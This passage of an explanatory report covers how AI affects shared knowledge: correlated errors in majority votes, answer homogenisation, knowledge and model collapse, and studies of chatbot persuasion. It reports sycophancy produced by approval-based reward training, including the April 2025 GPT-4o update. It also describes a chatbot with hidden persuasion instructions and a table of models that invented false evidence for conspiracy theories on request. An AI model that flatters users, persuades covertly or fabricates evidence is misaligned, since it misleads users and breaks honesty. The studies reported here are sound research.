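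Deliberately making advice less accurate could also backfire. In the model, people know exactly how accurate their advice is and make up for its weaknesses with effort, but real users often trust answers without opening the links. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a related model in which unreliable AI reduces people's effort by more than it contributes, so they get less done than they would without it. A regulator who made medical advice less accurate could leave patients with worse advice and no more knowledge.

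AI companies can encourage effort without adding mistakes. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores during maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. Oreopoulos and Low report that a version limited to tutor-like guidance avoided the harm. This approach would not work for all advice, because hints suit a student better than someone who needs to know tonight whether two medicines are safe together.

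The other remedy in the paper is to share human knowledge more widely, for example through public forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model, this always raises the long-run payoff without making anyone's advice worse. Fetzer argues in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* that markets reward private predictions more than checking and sharing what is true, and wants universities and public agencies to pay for the checking and sharing. The gains from sharing have limits, though. In very large communities with α at 1.2, making the community ten times larger raises the AI accuracy it can survive by only about 0.9 units of τ.

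Pooling many people's contributions assumes that their errors are independent, so that each contribution adds new information. If a thousand people post what the same chatbot told them, the community learns little more than it would from one post.

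## When many people rely on the same source

Correlated errors are mistakes that many people make together because they rely on the same source. A majority vote can correct scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that most of the voters share. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, it becomes more likely that most of them come up right.

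### What copying does to a majority

If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all instead copy one AI system that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes much more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because the group now has one judgement repeated 101 times.

It takes far fewer than 101 copiers to do most of this damage:

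| People who copy the AI | Average person is right | Majority is right | Majority is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% | 81% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% | 33% |
| 30 | 69% | 90% | 3% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% | 0% |

When 10 people copy the AI, the other 91 usually outvote them if it is wrong. When 30 people copy it, a correct majority needs 51 of the remaining 71 to be right when the AI is wrong, which rarely happens. Beyond 30 copiers, more copying barely reduces the majority's accuracy and still helps those who copy.

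Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the answers are for. Someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together is better off with a 90% chance of being right than a 60% one. The majority's accuracy matters more in elections and juries, and wherever people rely on others to notice their mistakes. It also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were right 99% of the time, copying it would be more accurate than going with the majority of the independent crowd.

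Using several AI systems helps if they make different mistakes. If the 101 people split about evenly between three systems, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If all three systems make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as with one system.

The 98% baseline is too high, because people's errors were never fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even people who vote in secret and never talk to each other share evidence, concepts and methods. A witness who lies convincingly may mislead most of a jury. In a more realistic version of the theorem, adding voters still helps, but a huge group's chance of being right only approaches the chance that its shared evidence points the right way (plus half the chance that the evidence points neither way). If all 101 people used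 to believe one newspaper that was right 80% of the time, switching to the AI would make both the individuals and the majority more accurate.

### An AI system that learns from the people it advises

In that example the AI's accuracy stayed fixed. But language models learn from what people write, which increasingly includes what a language model has told them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. It starts with people who each have one estimate of an unknown number, such as the cost of a planned bridge. Each estimate is the truth plus an independent random error, so the best available answer is the plain average of the estimates.

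People then talk. In every period, each person adopts a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. This is the DeGroot model, a standard way to describe how opinions spread. An AI system joins the conversation by averaging people's beliefs and feeding the result back:

AI's next output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

Person's next belief = (1 − β) × what they hear from others + β × AI's last output

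The model has four main terms:

- The training weights are the weights in the AI's average. A person who posts a lot online might have a high one.
- Adoption, β, is how much a person relies on the AI.
- Persistence, ρ, is how much of its last output the AI keeps. A low ρ means fast retraining.
- The learning gap is the distance between the belief everybody ends up with and the plain average of the original estimates.

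Everyone ends up with the same belief, but it can be a poor one because some people's estimates count for too much in forming it. The AI helps if it reduces the learning gap.

An example with three people shows how AI can shift influence. Suppose A, B and C all give A's belief a weight of 0.5 and split the rest equally between B and C. Without AI, A's original estimate has a weight of 0.5 in the shared belief, although the ideal is 1/3. With an AI system that treats B and C alike, and with β and ρ both at 0.5, A's final weight is the mean of 0.5 and A's training weight. If A's training weight is 0.7, the final weight is 0.6, which is worse than having no AI. If it is 1/6, the final weight is 1/3, which is ideal. A balanced training weight of 1/3 gives a final weight of 0.42, which is better than having no AI but still gives A too much influence.

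The right training weight depends on the other settings. If ρ rises to 0.9, the AI has more influence on the outcome, and a training weight of 1/6 lowers A's final weight to 0.22, which is too low. Any training weight for A from 1/6 to just under 1/2 makes the learning gap smaller here at any retraining speed, so this example does not show that fast retraining is harmful.

### Fast retraining and divided societies

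The result about speed concerns a society with a majority and a minority group, in which people mostly listen to their own group. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would shrink the learning gap at every level of segregation within a range, and for every combination of adoption in the two groups. They call this robust improvement, and it matters because developers will not know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on AI. They prove that ρ has a threshold. When retraining is slower than the threshold, a range of training weights achieves robust improvement. When it is faster, no such range exists, so at best a few exact values could work.

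The majority's estimates circulate within the majority and get counted many times. If an AI system retrains quickly, it learns from the resulting distorted beliefs and feeds them back to everyone, which distorts the next round of training. A slower system still reflects people's earlier beliefs, which were closer to their independent estimates.

The test is demanding, because an AI system that fails it might still improve learning in a particular society. The proof also assumes a range of segregation that extends to extreme levels. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range has to include societies in which people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Acemoglu and colleagues say that this condition is stronger than necessary.

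The model also leaves out the main reason to retrain quickly, which is that the world changes. Nobody in it receives new evidence after the first estimate, so being out of date does not make an AI system less accurate. In practice it can, as when Copilot named a dead pope. The result is best read as a warning about retraining on text that AI has already influenced, not as a case against fresh information.

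Slower retraining does not fix badly chosen data either. In a version where both groups rely on AI equally, giving the majority more than a threshold share of the training weight always makes learning worse, and the damage grows with segregation. The threshold is 80% for a majority that makes up two-thirds of the population. When people rely only a little on AI, favouring the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and fails when they barely talk.

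### One global system or several local ones

The model's other main result compares one AI system for everybody with several specialised ones. This version of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of one of them. Each topic has a local aggregator, which could be a local newspaper or an AI system. It draws only on the group that knows the topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none, and that replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one.

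Much of this follows from how the paper defines the two designs. The local aggregators already draw on the right people for their topics. The global one has to use the same training weights for both topics, so it cannot give more weight to farmers on crops and to nurses on hospitals. People who know nothing about a topic also start with a belief of zero, which the global system averages in as if it were an opinion. A real language model may do better, because it can draw on medical journals for one question and a local newspaper for another. The theorem is therefore a good argument for preserving specialised sources and for training that takes expertise into account, but a weaker argument that one widely used model must do worse than many small ones.

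### How similar different models' answers are

People gain less from consulting a second chatbot the more its answers resemble the first one's. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

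Jiang and colleagues give lower scores, 0.1 to 0.2, for randomly paired answers, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. Two texts about iPhone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a text about religion. The current version of the paper says the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison by pairing the original study's answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.71 does not show that two models had the same idea. Some convergence remained, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

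When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people today would give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them, because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

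Asking a model to avoid clichés as a poet would, or to avoid what most language models would write, cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers with a clear central idea. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

None of this directly measures correlated errors. Two chatbots that use the same metaphor haven't made an error, and two that name the same pope may both be right. The jury arithmetic depends on how often different models give the same wrong answer, which a similarity score doesn't measure. Still, a narrow range of answers is a loss when a question has many good ones. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) tested leading models in two subject areas and found that they often reduced a large set of valid answers to a small standard set.

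### Which ideas disappear

A similarity score also does not show what is missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) counted how often models mentioned different solutions to climate change. They compared models from eight open families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. They asked for the best or most promising solution in 64 wordings, repeating each wording 50 times, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

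Renewable energy gained the most. Its odds of appearing in an answer were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small models without post-training. A rise from 10% of answers to about 83%, for example, would be a 45-fold increase in odds. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less common.

The wording of the requests explains part of this. Many were for one "concrete" solution in a single sentence, which leaves little room for a second idea and favours technology over political change. Renewable energy may also be a good answer. Post-training removes errors and abuse too, so the range of answers a model gives before it isn't an ideal. But a reader who asks for the best solution and gets one sentence won't learn which other options the model could have described, and other readers will mostly get the same answer.

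The shift does not always favour the same kind of policy. When Peter and colleagues repeated the test for poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became much more common after post-training, and reform of landlords' practices became much less common. The cheaper versions of newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than older models did, and political and economic alternatives even less often.

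ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, kept more of the original range, though it also tended to leave out alternative economic systems. This is modest support for specialised models. Having the commercial models brainstorm before answering helped a little. The tests did not include web search, which could restore missing ideas.

### Peterson's knowledge collapse

A narrow range of answers does more lasting harm if people forget that other answers exist. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and their sense of what is available and worth seeking. By this definition, the contents of an intact archive can be lost in practice because nobody thinks they are worth looking up. In the incentive model, the same term means that general knowledge dwindles to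 nothing.

Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people each choose to draw a sample from the whole curve, draw a cheaper sample from AI, or draw none. The AI samples come only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples. People earn more when their sample brings the public curve closer to the truth, so they have a reason to look for neglected knowledge. They learn from earlier rounds which method pays better.

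The distance between the public curve and the truth runs from 0, when they match, to 1, when they do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount on AI samples, 0.22 with a 20% discount, and 0.40 with a 50% discount.

These figures depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that the AI's samples leave out more than 40% of the curve. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The second is that a new generation arrives every ten rounds, assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range, and searches only within it. Without this turnover, public knowledge lost some of its tails but did not keep getting worse. The damage was also smaller when people learned quickly that rare knowledge was valuable. In the simulation, then, the main danger is forgetting, which libraries, archives and teachers who know what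 the AI leaves out can help prevent.

The same paper illustrates a neglected tail with a small test. Peterson repeatedly asked two early language models to list twenty languages. They listed Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian.

### Model collapse

Models can lose knowledge in a similar way. Model collapse is the decline of AI systems trained on the output of earlier AI systems. Suppose one in 100 of an old model's texts mentions a rare style of church, and a new model learns only from 100 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the style, in which case neither the new model nor any model trained on its texts learns of it. Rare subjects disappear first, and later the output can stop resembling the original texts. Peterson reproduces an example from the research that introduced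 the term "model collapse", in which a small model had to continue a passage about medieval church towers and, by the ninth generation, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Keeping the human texts prevents this runaway decline. In the church example, the style cannot vanish if developers train each new model on the original texts as well as the new ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on AI output, and reports several studies in which accumulating human data reduced it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 result that, when human data is kept, a model's error stays within a limit no matter how many generations follow.

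Other results sound more pessimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse persists even when developers mix human and AI data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1% of its training data is AI-generated. These results can be consistent with the earlier findings, because a model's error may stay within a limit even after more data stops helping. Old human texts protect models from degrading into nonsense, but models may also need a steady supply of new ones. Those come from the reporters, volunteers and experts whose work AI answers can undercut.

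Future training data will mix human and AI writing. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of articles published by US news outlets. Developers can try to filter out such text, but *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a case that no filter for AI writing would catch. A journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article based on its list without AI help. If a chatbot later retrieves the article, it will look like independent support for the chatbot's own opinion. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results create a similar loop, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

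### Are AI answers narrower than what people read before?

Most studies of narrowing compare models with each other or with their own earlier versions. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared models with web search. They gave 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, 200 requests for information on each of 155 topics. They then split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning and scored how varied they were. The score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety, so a model that scores 2,000 is twice as diverse as one that scores 1,000. For comparison, they also scored up to 40 of Google's top pages on each topic.

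Every model's output was less diverse than the web pages. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average diversity score of 2,621, while the web pages averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the method understates the diversity of the search results. But in most model families, newer versions produced more diverse output than older ones, which is evidence against a steady decline in diversity. Giving models retrieved web pages also made their output considerably more diverse. Larger models produced less diverse output than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same facts.

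A wider range of claims is not always better. The score counts a false claim the same as a true one, so some of the extra variety on the web could come from errors. It also measures the variety a whole population could find rather than what each person reads, and hardly anybody opens 40 pages on a topic. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked on average less than one ordinary result per search even when the AI summary was hidden. If most of them chose the same top result, they relied on a common source too, and an AI answer that combined several pages could have shown each of them more claims.

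Peterson notes that after the Second World War, critics feared that having only a few television channels would make everyone think alike. AI answers are probably narrower than the open web, but they may not be narrower than an evening bulletin or a single daily newspaper, and Wright and colleagues did not test either. Chatbots can also tailor their answers to each user, which could make people's errors less alike, though tailoring has its own risks.

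The gap also varies by country. Wright and colleagues checked the models' claims about eight countries against Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five countries and the local version better for none. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of those five countries is therefore more likely to get the account English speakers have written. Retrieval made answers more diverse mainly where the search results were varied, and it helped most for topics about the United States and a few other large countries. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, which may have left out many local pages.

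## How AI systems persuade and flatter

A chatbot can change what someone believes by supplying arguments and facts, tailoring its case to that person, or agreeing with what they already think. Researchers have tested all three, usually by paying people to talk to a chatbot and comparing their beliefs before and after. So far, supplying facts has changed beliefs the most, and tailoring has added little. Agreement can make people surer of a view without giving them any new reason to hold it.

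### Facts and arguments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations took about nine minutes and, on average across versions of the test, moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's side than the control group. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

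The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values. Across the eight strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, but both suggest that using more facts makes a model more persuasive.

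Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power used for training. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. When a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model at each turn, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot too.

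Views of presidential candidates were harder to move, at least in the United States. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues that randomly assigned people to a chatbot promoting one candidate or the other. In the US experiment, which had about 2,300 participants and took place two months before the 2024 election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, perhaps because fewer of them had fixed opinions of the candidates.

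*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect on voters remained after a month. It compares the results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the chatbots' effect was measured on a scale of support for a candidate, and someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris will probably still vote for Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

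Chatbots can change people's actions as well as their stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects in experiments with 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses or donate money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. The conversations were typed, which suits a language model because it can produce a page of facts faster than any debater can type.

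### How much tailoring adds

Two studies found little clear benefit from personalising AI messages, despite a common fear that chatbots will use what they know about someone's age, politics and worries to find the argument that works on them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

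Both results concern personal profiles, but any chatbot can also tailor its case during a conversation by answering a person's objections. In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance. The message still had about 70% of the conversation's effect, even though it couldn't respond to objections.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

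In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI system then argued against their particular reasons. Belief fell substantially, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could not change such beliefs, because people hold them for other reasons, such as distrust or loyalty to a group.

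To find out why, the same researchers ran two new experiments with 2,193 Americans, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In one, average belief in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale. It fell by only 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Among participants who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23% of the treated group ended up leaning towards disbelief, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most people became less sure of the theory without giving it up.

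The other experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell about as much when people knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when it had instructions to inform rather than persuade, and when its replies were half as long. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, with belief falling by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. The comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may still have mattered a little. In the experiment with the control group, a single message answering the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

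Deference to a machine does not explain the effect either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite people knowing that they are AI, not because of it. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. Few people can, because they would need detailed knowledge of whatever a believer brings up, such as chemtrails, the moon landing or a detail of the 11 September attacks.

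### How approval ratings teach a model to flatter

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so makes its replies less accurate. Training can produce it unintentionally. In one stage, a model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If one signal is user approval, and users tend to approve of replies that take their side, the model learns to take their side whether or not they are right.

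ChatGPT became more sycophantic in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

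The results of OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had caused the problem.

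More recently, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they sent 60 standard messages about decisions to 102 models from 17 companies and rated the replies. But the test covered only first replies, and OpenAI has seen cases in which a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse.

### What flattering advice does to judgment

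Agreeable evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose you have to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers. You think there is a 50% chance that the rule is "all even" and a 50% chance that any numbers will do. If any numbers will do, a random set is all even one time in eight. You ask a chatbot for examples, and it picks two all-even sets to match your guess. If you take them for random examples, your confidence should rise to about 98%:

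1 / (1 + 1/8 × 1/8) ≈ 0.98

But you have learned nothing about which rule is correct, because the chatbot would have picked even numbers under either one. In the paper's experiment, 105 people used an ordinary version of GPT, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds.

Flattery may do more damage when the user is quarrelling with someone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies with 1,604 people. Participants in one study read replies to invented dilemmas, and those in the other discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds. People whose AI took their side were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose AI did not. The studies compared agreeable AI with less agreeable AI, so they do not show whether people would have done better without AI.

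Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But after using it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them further apart than deciding alone. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

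One explanation is that people expect flattery from a chatbot, so they discount its praise but still learn from the facts and counterarguments it mentions. In the number puzzle, someone who knew that the chatbot had picked examples to please them would not become more confident. People who seldom used AI converged less, which is consistent with their not having learned to discount its praise.

The kind of decision probably matters too. A chatbot has a lot of information about investing that its user may lack, but it has only one side's account of a quarrel, so it has fewer facts that could give it grounds to disagree.

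Competition might still push companies towards more flattery, as the OpenAI case suggests. But people in the experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so users may like some validation without wanting ever more of it.

### When people choose what to talk about

Most of these experiments put people in conversations the researchers had planned. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion during everyday use. The team built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

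For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

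| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The single conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight-week campaign. The campaign's effect on support for the $1,500 payment was too small to distinguish from zero.

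One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it. Rarity does not fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people whose chatbot did argue its assigned side. A passing remark also contains far fewer facts than a conversation devoted to the subject.

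Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and knew they were in a study, so the experiment did not entirely reflect ordinary use. It also tested only one cautious set of instructions on one issue. A company that steered its chatbot through training rather than instructions might persuade people more. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence on the effects of covert persuasion when people choose their own topics. No similar study exists for conspiracy theories or flattering advice, so the effects found in those experiments remain unknown in everyday use.

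People do voluntarily talk to chatbots about politics, but these conversations are a small share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These small shares can still add up to many people. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

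### When private conversations unite or divide people

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that similar models could narrow the range of ideas people express, and that personalised, sycophantic conversations could harden the views each person already holds. These two dangers seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues think AI is already making ideas more alike and may eventually fragment them.

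A calculation shows how both could come from the same chatbot. Suppose two groups average 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, a gap of 40. The chatbot gives everyone the same facts, which move each group 20% of the way towards a common point and shrink the gap to 32. It also flatters everyone, which pushes each group 3 points back towards its own side. The final gap is 38, slightly smaller than at the start. If flattery pushed each group back more than 4 points, they would end up further apart than they began.

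Groups that start close together are easier to divide. If the initial gap is 10 points, the facts close only 2, and the same 3-point push widens the gap to 14. Flattery also outweighs facts more easily on matters of taste or loyalty, where a chatbot has few relevant facts to offer.

Supporters of both parties have to see the facts and believe them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people had been warned that it was politically biased. If only one party's supporters distrust a chatbot, only the other party's may change their views, and the gap between them can widen. The same could happen if each side chose a chatbot that selected facts to suit that side.

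A smaller gap between people's views is not always an improvement, because they may all have moved towards the same mistake, as can happen when many people copy one AI system.

### What decides whether persuasion spreads the truth

People respond to what looks like evidence, and few can check it in the middle of a conversation with a chatbot. This weakens the argument that persuasive AI favours accurate beliefs. The argument is still a good one, because evidence changes minds, true claims usually have more of it, and a chatbot can find relevant evidence for almost any question.

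In the British political experiments, AI fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the instructions that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Rand, a co-author, suspects that a model told to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

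Made-up claims may not make a chatbot much more persuasive. Telling one model to use made-up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a chatbot could stick to the truth without becoming much less convincing.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version changed belief by about as much in each direction.

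When the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but now raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people with true statements by leaving out their context, as slanted news sites can.

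Models also differ in how readily they promote falsehoods. The researchers gave four leading models of early 2026 permission to invent evidence and told them to argue for the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
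| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people believed the theory less afterward. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking may no longer hold. GPT-5.2 still shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly refuses this kind of request, though the other three show that capability alone does not ensure refusal.

Truth did have an advantage in what people were willing to share. After conversations arguing against a theory, the proportion of people who said they would publicly share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting a theory had much smaller effects on sharing, even when they changed private beliefs just as much. The posts were mock-ups, but other research has found that stated intentions to share are a useful guide to real behaviour.

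Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the chatbot's false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But that correction came immediately after the deception and addressed each false claim, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive one.

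## When fabricating is cheaper than checking

A chatbot can invent a quotation from a politician in a second, but a reporter checking it has to search transcripts, phone the politician's office and wait for a reply. Fabricating was easier than checking long before language models existed, but AI has widened the gap because it produces fluent text and realistic pictures for almost nothing.

AI also makes some checking easier. Software can quickly compare a claim with existing records, to see whether a cited article exists or whether a photograph said to show today's flood was already online in 2019. But records alone are often not enough to establish whether soldiers shelled a monastery last night, or whether a laboratory gave a drug to 40 patients. Someone has to go and look, or find a witness, and AI has done little to make that easier.

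When checkers are barely keeping up, a modest rise in volume can overwhelm them. Suppose a journal's editors can assess 120 papers a month and receive 100. If AI helps authors write 50% more, the editors receive 150 and fall behind by 30 every month. After a year, 360 papers are waiting, which is three months' work. The editors have to keep authors waiting, turn papers away unread or spend less time on each one.

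Fact-checkers can be more selective, because they can ignore a false post that nobody reads. The number of fabrications matters less to them than the number that people read.

### What two influence campaigns made, and what spread

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

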